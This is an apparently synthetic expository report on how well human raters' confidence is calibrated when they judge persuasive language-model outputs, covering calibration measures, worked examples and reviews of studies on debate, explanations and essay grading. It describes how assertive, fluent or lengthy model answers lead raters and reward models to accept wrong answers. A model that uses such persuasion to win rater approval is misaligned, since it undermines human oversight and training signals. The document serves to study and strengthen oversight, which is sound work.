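# Calibration of human raters' confidence when judging persuasive model outputs

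## What it means for a rater's confidence to be calibrated

Calibration is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Meteorologists and psychologists have measured calibration for decades. It also matters for language models, because developers rely on people to judge the models' outputs.

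A rater is a person who judges a model's answer. Often the rater can't fully check the answer, because the argument may run to many pages or depend on documents the rater has never seen. The rater still gives a verdict and, in many studies, a confidence, which is the rater's probability that the verdict, or the answer itself, is correct. A developer may then train the model on the verdict. A company may accept the work if the rater is confident enough, and otherwise pay an expert to check it again. Confident mistakes do the most damage in this case because nobody rechecks them.

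A persuasive output raises a rater's belief that it is correct, whether or not it is. The extra belief does no harm when the output is right, but the worry is that confidence and accuracy diverge when it is wrong. This gap can be measured if the terms are defined carefully.

### What happens to the verdict

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train models on raters' judgments. Raters either pick the better of two outputs written for the same request or score a single output, and training then adjusts the model to produce more of what they approved. Whether an output is true affects training only through the raters' judgments. Their confidence is often not recorded, so a rater who slightly preferred one output and a rater who was certain it was better can submit the same answer.

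People are too slow to score every output that this training consumes, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would approve. In its common form the reward model gives each output a number $r$, and the gap between two numbers yields a predicted probability that a rater prefers output A to output B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

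A reward model's predicted probability that raters will prefer an output can match their choices perfectly and still be a poor guide to which output is correct. If raters regularly approve a fluent falsehood, a model that accurately predicts their choices will give it a high score.

Debate is a procedure for questions on which the model knows more than the rater. Two models argue for opposing answers and the rater, whom debate researchers call a judge, decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested a version in which the debaters could read a science-fiction story, while the judges saw only a question about it, two candidate answers and the debaters' arguments. The debate lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument, and a software tool marked which quotations came from the story. Human judges answered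 with a probability between 5% and 95%. The researchers measured a debater's persuasiveness by how often judges picked its side, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

In consultancy, one model argues without an opponent for an answer the researchers assigned it, right or wrong, and the judge can question it before deciding. Khan and colleagues ran consultancies for both the correct and the incorrect answer to each question, so a judge had no reason at the outset to think the consultant was more likely to be right than wrong. They also allowed the consultant 300 words per argument, to match the amount of text in a debate. Consultancy is closer than debate to everyday chatbot use, where a person reads one fluent answer and has to work out whether it is right, although a good chatbot is wrong far less than half the time.

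### Sure of what?

Researchers ask raters how confident they are about two different things. One is the output, as in "how likely is it that this answer is correct?", which raters answer on a scale from 0 to 100%. The other is the rater's own choice between two options. Here the scale runs from 50 to 100%, because a rater who thought the chosen option less likely than the other would have chosen the other. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) illustrate the difference in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research. A person asked for the probability that absinthe is a precious stone may use the whole scale, which makes this a full-range task. If the person is instead asked to choose between "a precious stone" and "a liqueur" and then say how sure they are of the choice, they use only the upper half, which makes it a half-range task.

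When the verdict is simply "correct" or "incorrect", a rater's confidence in it is the larger of $c$ and $1-c$, where $c$ is the probability the rater gives to the output being correct. Confidence in the verdict and $c$ can move in opposite directions. Suppose a rater gives a wrong answer a 20% chance of being correct, and a more polished wording of it 45%. The verdict is "incorrect" both times, but confidence in it drops from 80% to 55% while belief in the output more than doubles. A study that recorded only confidence in verdicts would show that the polish made this rater less sure.

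Errors can also cancel on the full range. For example, a rater might say 95% about half the outputs, of which 80% are correct, and 5% about the other half, of which 20% are correct. The average report is 50%, which matches the share of outputs that are correct, so the rater has no overall bias towards belief. But the rater is still overconfident, because they are 95% sure of every verdict and only 80% of their verdicts are right.

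The half range doesn't let raters report confidence below 50%, so they can't be perfectly calibrated on questions they get right less than half the time. Even raters who admit to guessing are overconfident on these questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn about such "deceptive" questions, giving the example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. A set of persuasive wrong outputs could have the same effect, and the measured overconfidence would then depend partly on how the researchers chose the items.

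In educational testing, "calibrating" raters instead means bringing their scores into line with a common standard, for instance by having examiners mark the same sample essays and discuss the differences. Neighbouring fields use the word similarly. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), a comparison of human and machine interpreters, reports under rater "calibration" how closely two experts agreed when they separately scored five human performances. Their agreement on accuracy of meaning was 0.970, where 1 is perfect, though with only five performances the interval around that figure reached down to 0.741. Such agreement is useful, but it doesn't measure confidence, since two raters can give identical marks and both be certain and wrong.

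### The measures

When confidence is stated as a probability, calibration is a property of a set of judgements. A single wrong verdict at 70% confidence doesn't show that a rater is miscalibrated, because the rater allowed for a 30% chance of error. But if a person assigns 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, as in an example from Lichtenstein and colleagues, that person is miscalibrated. Their formal condition for calibration is that, over the long run, the share of true statements among those assigned a given probability equals that probability. A rater who says 80% is therefore overconfident if 70% of those judgements prove correct, and underconfident if 95% do.

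To check whether a rater's confidence is calibrated, researchers need gold items, which are test items whose correct answers they know. This requirement is awkward because raters' confidence matters most on items where nobody could establish the correct answer.

Let a rater make $N$ judgements. For judgement $i$ the rater states probability $p_i$, and the outcome $y_i$ is 1 if the thing judged was correct and 0 if it was not. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus the share correct, when that difference is positive:

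$$\text{Overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)$$

This shows the direction of the error, but excess at one level of confidence can hide a shortfall at another. Expected calibration error avoids the cancelling by treating each level separately. Group the judgements by stated probability, so that group $k$ holds the $n_k$ judgements at which the rater said $P_k$, and let $o_k$ be the share of them that proved correct. Then

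$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\left| o_k - P_k \right|$$

which is the average gap between what the rater said and what happened. Machine-learning researchers use this measure heavily, and Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, lists seven weaknesses of it. The most serious for present purposes is that a know-nothing can get a perfect result. If 60% of outputs are correct, a rater who says 60% every time, without reading any of them, has an expected calibration error of zero.

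What this rater lacks is resolution, the ability to give different reports to correct and incorrect judgements. The Brier score responds to calibration and resolution together. It is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that raters do best on average by stating what they really believe. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives the split in a compact form, which in the present notation, with $\bar{o}$ for the overall share correct, is

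$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - P_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is similar to expected calibration error, but it averages the squared gaps between confidence and the share of correct judgements instead of the absolute gaps. The name is misleading because a high value means poor calibration, and Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, suggest calling it "miscalibration" instead. Resolution increases as the groups differ more in their share of correct judgements, and because it is subtracted, higher resolution improves the score. Uncertainty is the score a rater would get by always reporting the overall share of correct judgements as their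 confidence. It is largest, at 0.25, when half of the judgements are correct, and zero when all or none are.

The split suits people better than machines because, as Lane points out, it works only when the same probability comes up more than once. Human forecasters tend to repeat figures such as 70% or 80%. An algorithm may never repeat a number, so an analyst has to sort its reports into bins first, and the results depend on the bins chosen.

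### One hundred answers

Suppose a rater reads 100 answers from a language model, 75 of which are correct, and estimates the probability that each one is correct. The answers are plainly written in one version of this example, and in the other the model has made them more persuasive without changing which are correct.

| Version | Rater says | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
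| Plain | 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Plain | 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Persuasive | 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Persuasive | 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

With plain outputs, the rater is perfectly calibrated. Each correct answer at 60% confidence adds $(0.6-1)^2 = 0.16$ to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so the group averages 0.24. The answers at 90% confidence average 0.09, and the Brier score for all hundred answers is 0.165.

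Persuasive writing raises the rater's mean confidence from 75% to 87.5%, while the share of correct judgments stays at 75%, so the rater is now overconfident by 12.5 percentage points. Expected calibration error is also 0.125, because the rater is overconfident in both groups. The Brier score rises by 0.036 to 0.201.

| | Plain | Persuasive | Persuasive, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (miscalibration) | 0 | 0.016 | 0 |
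| Resolution | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.201 | 0.185 |

Miscalibration accounts for 0.016 of the rise. The other 0.020 comes from lost resolution, because the accuracy gap between the rater's confident and hesitant reports has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 10.

The last column shows what happens if an analyst who knows the outcomes rescales the reports, writing 70% wherever the rater said 80%, and 80% wherever the rater said 95%. The Brier score falls from 0.201 to 0.185, and further rescaling cannot lower it. Siegert proves that the improvement from this kind of correction always equals the reliability term. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert make the general point that such statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but can never improve resolution. In the example, the 50 answers to which the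 rater gave 80% include 15 wrong ones, and any new number the analyst writes applies to the right and wrong answers alike. Telling them apart requires gathering new information about the answers themselves.

Correcting even the repairable part of this rater's miscalibration requires data on persuasive outputs. An analyst who had seen the rater judge only plain outputs would have found nothing to correct and would have left the inflated confidence reports unchanged.

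Real data are also noisier than the table. A rater who was perfectly calibrated at 80% would still get 35 or fewer right out of 50 about 6% of the time, so the ten-point gap in that group could be chance. The result at 95%, only 40 right out of 50, is very unlikely to be chance. Small groups also tend to inflate the reliability term and expected calibration error, because both measures count chance differences between observed shares and stated probabilities as miscalibration. Pooling many raters makes the groups larger, but Lichtenstein and colleagues caution that calibration is essentially a property of individuals and that pooling can hide the differences between them. For example, a rater who is ten points overconfident and another who is ten points underconfident can appear perfectly calibrated when their judgments are pooled.

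### Accepting some answers and passing on the rest

An organisation that uses raters may care less about scores than about which answers it can safely accept. It sets a confidence threshold, accepts the judgements above it, and sends the rest to an expert. Coverage is the share of judgements it accepts, and selective accuracy is the share of those that are right. In Khan and colleagues' debates without questions from the judge, for example, 65% of judgements passed a 75% confidence threshold, and 94% of those were right.

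If the organisation applies the same threshold to the hundred answers with plain outputs, it accepts the 50 that the rater put at 90%, for a coverage of 50% and a selective accuracy of 90%. It accepts five of the 25 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 20% (the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct). The expert receives the other 50 answers, 20 of which are wrong. With persuasive outputs, every confidence report clears the threshold. Coverage is 100%, selective accuracy is 75%, and the organisation accepts all 25 wrong answers without expert review.

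Rescaling helps a good deal here. Once the analyst has changed 80% to 70%, that group falls below the threshold again and goes to the expert, and the false positive rate drops from 100% to 40%. It does not return to 20% because the lost resolution leaves ten wrong answers in the accepted group, up from five. A stricter threshold would not help unless it rejected everything.

A graph of selective accuracy against coverage reveals little about calibration because it uses the rater's confidence only to rank the judgements. A rater who subtracted twenty points from every confidence report would get the same curve. The curve also reflects more than resolution. At full coverage it equals overall accuracy, so it starts higher for more accurate raters.

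### Reading a Brier score, or a seven-point scale

The Brier score depends heavily on how predictable the outcomes are and only weakly on modest errors in the stated probabilities. Stating a probability ten points away from the true one adds only 0.01 to the score on average. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, therefore includes taking a low score as a sign of good calibration among five common mistakes in medical statistics. In Hoessly's simulations, predictions of osteoporosis that were all ten points too high had a median Brier score of 0.064, while predictions of who smokes scored 0.168 even with no error in the probabilities. The osteoporosis predictions scored better because osteoporosis is rare, which makes a low score easy to get. Likewise, when raters judge different sets of outputs, the set on which the model is nearly always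 right will tend to give the better Brier score, whoever rates it.

The problem is worse when raters state confidence in their own verdicts, because the uncertainty term no longer describes the items. It becomes $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$, where $\bar{o}$ is the rater's own accuracy, so Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest calling it "knowledge". A rater who is right 75% of the time and always says 75% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.1875, while a rater who is right 95% of the time and always says 85% is ten points underconfident and scores 0.0575.

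Higher accuracy can lower a Brier score even when calibration is no better. Khan and colleagues overlook this in a caption that takes the lower Brier scores of judges in debates to indicate better calibration. Their judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. Judges who reported 88% confidence in every verdict after a debate and 78% after a consultancy would be perfectly calibrated under both procedures, but their Brier scores would be 0.106 and 0.172. (If the analyst instead scores the probability of a fixed option, higher accuracy has the same effect on the total score, through the resolution term.) The judges may well have been better calibrated in debates too, but the evidence for that has to come from the calibration curves or the reliability term.

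Many studies ask raters to mark their confidence on a scale from 1 ("not at all sure") to 7 ("very sure") rather than give a probability. These marks can show resolution, which is how well a rater's confidence distinguishes correct judgements from incorrect ones. For example, if 90% of the verdicts marked 7 are correct but only 55% of those marked 2 are, an organisation could use the marks to set a confidence threshold. The marks cannot show calibration, because a 6 does not stand for any particular percentage of correct judgements, so there is nothing to compare with the rater's actual accuracy. If researchers convert the marks into percentages afterwards, they test their choice of conversion more than the rater's calibration.

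A rise in raters' confidence ratings does not by itself show that they have become overconfident. Suppose their average confidence rating is 4 on plain outputs and 5.5 on persuasive ones, and they are equally accurate on both. Their confidence has risen without any gain in accuracy to justify it. But they may have been underconfident at 4, in which case the persuasive writing could have brought their confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

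## How fluency, length and explanations raise confidence

A rater who can't check an answer has to judge it by how easily it reads, how long it is, how sure it sounds, how technical its vocabulary is and whether it gives reasons.

Among people these cues carry some information. Someone who knows a subject can usually say more about it, and say it more clearly, than someone who is guessing. A language model can write an equally clear and detailed case for a wrong answer, which breaks the link. By Bayes' rule, the weight a cue deserves depends on how much more often it comes with correct answers than with wrong ones:

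$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{cue})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a rater has learned from dealing with people that detailed explanations are twice as common with right answers as with wrong ones. A detailed explanation then raises the rater's confidence in an answer from 50% to 67% (odds of two to one). But if the model attaches such explanations to all its answers, they are no evidence of correctness, so the rater should have stayed at 50% and is now 17 points overconfident. Resolution has not improved either, because confidence rose equally for right and wrong answers.

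### Easy to read, easy to believe

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people short factual statements in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily read statements true more often. Technical wording that makes a text harder to read can therefore make it less convincing. Daniel Oppenheimer reported in 2006 that needlessly long words lowered readers' opinion of an author's intelligence.

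Length and the presence of reasons can persuade too. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1984) gave students either three or nine arguments for a new exam requirement. Students whom the requirement would not affect found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak, while students who expected to sit the exam attended to the arguments' quality. Ellen Langer and colleagues found in 1978 that people at a photocopier let a stranger go first about as readily for an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") as for a real one, if the favour was small. In both experiments these cues had less effect when people had more at stake, and a rater who works through a stranger's questions for a small fee probably has little at stake.

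A fluent explanation can also make readers overestimate their own understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people overrate how well they understand everyday devices such as zips, and lower their ratings after trying to explain them. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, writing that readers find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one. This matters for rating because a rater who thinks they follow every step will also expect to notice a wrong one. Koch also describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed high after the system was gone.

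### Users' confidence and the model's own

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the problem most directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They compared the probability a model assigned to its answer with the probability a person assigned to the same answer after reading the model's explanation.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence using the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D. For short trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". The 301 participants, recruited online in the United States, did not see these probabilities. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations that the model wrote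 when asked simply to explain its answer.

The table gives expected calibration error, where lower is better, and the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a rater who can't tell them apart and 1 for one who always can, so it measures resolution regardless of overall confidence.

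| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | Multiple choice | Multiple choice | Short answer |
| Calibration error: model's own probabilities | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, wording matched to model | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model's own probabilities | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
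| AUC: people, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: people, wording matched to model | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration error was roughly twice the models', mostly because people were overconfident. On the trivia questions, the difference was small. The models had much better resolution on both kinds of question. Their own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while people reading the explanations did only a little better than chance.

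Some of the overconfidence could come from the choice of questions. The researchers included many questions on which the model was unsure, so that they could cover the whole range of model confidence evenly. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of the larger trivia sample but on only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a participant who correctly expected its usual performance would have been 22 points too confident. The choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM 2 was right about half the time on both the selected questions and the full set, and people's calibration error was highest for that model.

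The participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves with the model's help, they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who rated their own expertise above 50% were no better calibrated than the rest.

### Longer explanations and plainer doubt

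In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations shown to another 179 people. Each answer began with a statement that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long version, depending on the model, 24 to 34 for the short version, and 9 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

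People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after the bare statement. The evidence for the second step was the stronger of the two. It is also the step at which reasons first appear, so the result concerns the presence of reasons as well as length. Average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one. The extra text raised confidence without helping anyone tell right from wrong. (Steyvers and colleagues cite Oppenheimer's study as support for an effect of length, but that study concerned needlessly long words and found that they hurt.)

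The model's stated certainty also had a strong effect on raters' confidence, which was lowest after "not sure" and highest after "sure" for every model. To estimate what would happen if this wording matched the model's own probabilities, the researchers reanalysed the second experiment instead of running a new one. They kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" when the model's probability was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" when it was above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" when it was higher. Both calibration and resolution improved for all three models, as the table shows.

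These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the results for GPT-3.5 were a calibration error of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, which are weaker than with the best cut-offs but still better than with ordinary explanations. Another experiment with 81 people, in which the model rewrote its ordinary explanation to sound more or less sure, gave similar results. How people would behave with an assistant that always hedged in this way remains untested, and they might learn to rely on its hedges.

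The gain in resolution is consistent with the wording carrying new information. "I am not sure" appeared more often with wrong answers, so people had reason to give it some weight, whereas the ordinary explanations had sounded much the same whether the answer was right or wrong. The information came from the model's probabilities, and it would be less useful if a model trained on human approval learned to sound sure in every case. The new wording helped people see which answers were doubtful, but it didn't help them answer more questions correctly, because they had no better answer to give.

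### Errors that assertive wording hides

An earlier study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), found that tone affects whether raters notice mistakes. The researchers told five language models to write either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". The tasks were summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to questions. Paid raters, who did not see the style instructions, marked each response for several kinds of error. The researchers also checked about 60 responses per style themselves to estimate the true error rate.

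Raters found factual errors in 7.1% of cautiously worded responses but in only 2.2% of assertively worded ones. When the authors checked for errors themselves, they found them in 12.5% of the cautious responses and 24.6% of the assertive ones. The authors' figures rest on few responses, so the assertive ones may not have contained more errors. But there was no sign that they contained fewer, and raters reported less than a third as many. Another weakness is that the authors knew what they were testing, but the drop in the raters' figure doesn't depend on the authors' checks.

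Technical wording affected error detection much less than assertiveness did. Raters found factual errors in 5.1% of simply worded responses and 4.4% of complex ones, a difference that was not significant. Complexity correlated with higher ratings for overall quality, but less strongly than assertiveness did.

The instructions told these raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of responses, and median pay came to over £13 an hour, which suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair and may not have checked much. Hosking and colleagues also found that raters marked a response as less factual when it answered a different request from the one shown, which resembles the halo effects known from essay marking. The study shows that assertive wording makes raters more likely to accept wrong statements, but it does not measure calibration,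 because the researchers did not ask raters how confident they were.

### Experiments with model-written explanations

Several experiments from 2026 test whether a model's explanation helps people beyond the answer itself. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then saw its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and did not increase further with the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61 on the study's scale) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. Some of that rise could come from considering the question a third time.

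The rise was larger in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Twenty-eight people predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, first without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer and then with it. Average confidence went from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their confidence rose steeply with very little gain in accuracy, which may or may not have left them overconfident.

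In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people with a high-school education to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose questions that the participants would struggle to check. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates while working towards an answer), a summary of that trace, an explanation defending the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

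| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong (false positive rate) | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasons in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The paper's summary calls reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", which is a stronger description than its results support. Reasons in favour raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 4, and reasoning traces did not raise acceptance of wrong answers. The low false positive rate with reasons both for and against is encouraging but uncertain, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. With samples that small, chance alone would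 produce a gap of seven points or more between groups roughly a third of the time.

Palod and colleagues asked participants after each problem whether the explanation had helped them see how the model reached its answer. Among people shown reasoning traces, those who said yes accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, while those who said no accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. This fits the illusion of understanding, but people may also call an explanation helpful because they already believe the answer.

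### Two results that seem to conflict

Two other experiments appear to contradict each other. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found that confidence in wrong judgements rose as the material accompanying a prediction grew fuller. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found no clear effect of explanation type on calibration.

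Lukassen and colleagues used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers. Each model saw a forecast of one household's weekly electricity use and estimated which of four bands the forecasting error would fall into. When the models chose the wrong band, their average confidence was 3.46 out of 5 with only the basic data and 3.90 with all the information, including a written explanation.

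Most of that rise came from adding two sets of figures, on the forecasting system's past accuracy and on how much each input contributed to the forecast. These raised average confidence over all judgements from 3.33 to 3.81. Adding the explanation raised it to 3.92, but this increase was not statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the comparison in a second experiment, a similar increase, from 3.81 to 3.95, was significant. The explanation itself therefore has a small effect, if any.

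As a control in that second experiment, some judges saw an explanation written for a different week, which had no bearing on the forecast they were judging. Their confidence averaged 3.90, not significantly different from that of judges who saw the right explanation, and accuracy was similar in all conditions. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence regardless of its content. This would match the photocopier result, though the rise with the irrelevant explanation narrowly missed significance.

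When the researchers corrupted the input data so that the forecasts were unreliable, the judges recognised this in 30% of cases when they saw no explanation, but in only 15% when they saw one. The explanations described the corrupted data as if it made sense.

Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict either whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only this, while the rest also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of 20 predictions, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and then learned whether they had been right.

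Explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more often, at least in the neutral condition. Much of that increase seems to have come from wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive style did not raise the rate further, perhaps because its exaggerated language put readers off. To assess calibration, the researchers tested how steeply accuracy rose with confidence, and found no clear difference between explanation types.

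This steepness is closer to what this report calls resolution. If an explanation made every participant one point more confident on every prediction, the slope would not change. The only sign would be somewhat lower accuracy at each confidence rating, which is hard to detect when confidence and accuracy are loosely related. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer explanations similarly raised confidence but left AUC about the same. If they had measured only a slope, they too might have reported no effect. The difference in measures therefore explains much of the apparent conflict between the findings.

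Differences in the task may account for some of the rest. Marusich and colleagues' participants could weigh the table of facts for themselves and received feedback after every prediction, so they had a chance to notice that a convincing explanation could be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had little knowledge to test the explanations against. But no study varied feedback and checkability separately. Palod and colleagues came closest to a test by asking participants whether they could solve each problem. If one-sided explanations are harmful because people can't check them, the harm should be greatest among people who could not solve the problem. Of the answers these participants accepted, 54.3% were wrong without any explanation and 53.6% were wrong with reasons in favour, so there was no sign of extra harm. The comparison groups were small, and checkability remains a plausible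 explanation without direct support.

### When an explanation gives the rater something to check

An explanation deserves weight when it would look different to the rater if the answer were wrong. A quotation the rater can find in the source meets this condition, as does a calculation the rater can repeat. General remarks about why an answer makes sense usually don't.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. Each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. One team switched to an answer with 80% stated confidence rather than one with 95% because it trusted the first answer's citation more, and that answer was correct.

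Even these experts relied partly on surface features of the explanations. The researchers measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each predicted whether an answer was correct and whether the players adopted it. Coherent reasoning and a sound grasp of the question were among the best predictors of correctness, while quotation marks and similarity to the question's wording were among the best predictors of adoption. Grounding in evidence was the only leading predictor of both. Gor and colleagues note that the study was observational and that systems that cite clues well may simply be better systems.

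Explanations can also help when they show how the model's reasoning differs from the rater's. Koch cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which such explanations improved people's judgement of their own knowledge. A rater has something to compare the explanation with only after working through part of the problem, and can then find and examine the step where the model's reasoning differed.

Checkable details can mislead if nobody checks them. If players are drawn to quotation marks themselves, an invented quotation may be as persuasive as a real one. In Khan and colleagues' debates, software guarded against this by verifying quotations.

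## Confidence and surface quality in essay grading

Long before anyone rated language model outputs, teachers and examiners were grading essays, which have no single correct mark and can be well written but poorly argued. Researchers have been measuring graders' errors for over a century. Meadows and Billington's review of marking reliability cites Starch and Elliott, who reported in 1912 that teachers gave widely varying marks to the same English script.

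### What counts as an accurate grade

Researchers usually judge whether a grade is right by comparing it with trained experts' scores, but experts disagree too. *Do teachers spot AI?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) drew on a large collection of essays by German and Swiss students of English, which trained raters had scored from 0 to 5. Two raters gave exactly the same score to 62.5% of the essays. A grader as good as these experts should therefore be only about 62.5% sure of matching one of them. A grader who was 90% sure would be overconfident about matching an expert, but not necessarily about the essay's quality.

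Experts may also share a bias, such as overrating long essays, but this is hard to establish. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, analysed 2,389 essays from the same project. The students' proficiency in English and a few background facts explained 38% of the variation in the experts' scores, and adding word count raised this to 62%. The longer essays may have been better, since developing an argument takes space, or the experts may have given too much credit for length.

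The researchers then had 84 trainee teachers rate short, medium and long essays that the experts had scored equally. The trainees gave the short essays an average rating of 3.11 and the long ones 2.70. If the experts' scores are right, the trainees undervalued length. But if the experts over-reward length, a long essay can earn the same score with weaker content, and the trainees were right to rate it lower. Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that novices would be less biased than trained experts. But they also cite two studies in which experienced raters' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' scores, so the question remains open. A trainee whose confidence looks badly calibrated against these experts' scores could therefore turn out to be well calibrated if judged by a better standard.

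Experimenters can detect some grading errors without knowing the correct grade by making two versions of one essay that differ in a single feature. If the average grade for argument drops when only the spelling has changed, graders have made a mistake. But this method measures a shift in scores and doesn't supply the correct grades needed to test calibration.

### The halo effect

A halo effect occurs when a grader's impression of one feature changes their judgement of another, independent feature. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920.

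Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, tested for it with four essays by learners of English. They made two versions of each essay that differed only in spelling and punctuation errors, with either one or seven per 100 words. Trainee teachers scored the essays on separate scales with detailed descriptions of each level. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher the versions with fewer errors scored.

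| Scale | First experiment (51 trainees) | Second experiment (66 trainees) |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | 2.52 | 3.08 |
| Vocabulary | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Grammar | 0.86 | 1.66 |
| Overall task completion | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Organisation of paragraphs | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Support of arguments | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Introduction and conclusion | 0.29 | 0.67 |

The effect on introductions and conclusions in the first experiment was the only one too uncertain to count as a finding. In the second experiment, nearly half the trainees had read a one-sentence warning about the influence of spelling, and the warning reduced the halo effect on three scales.

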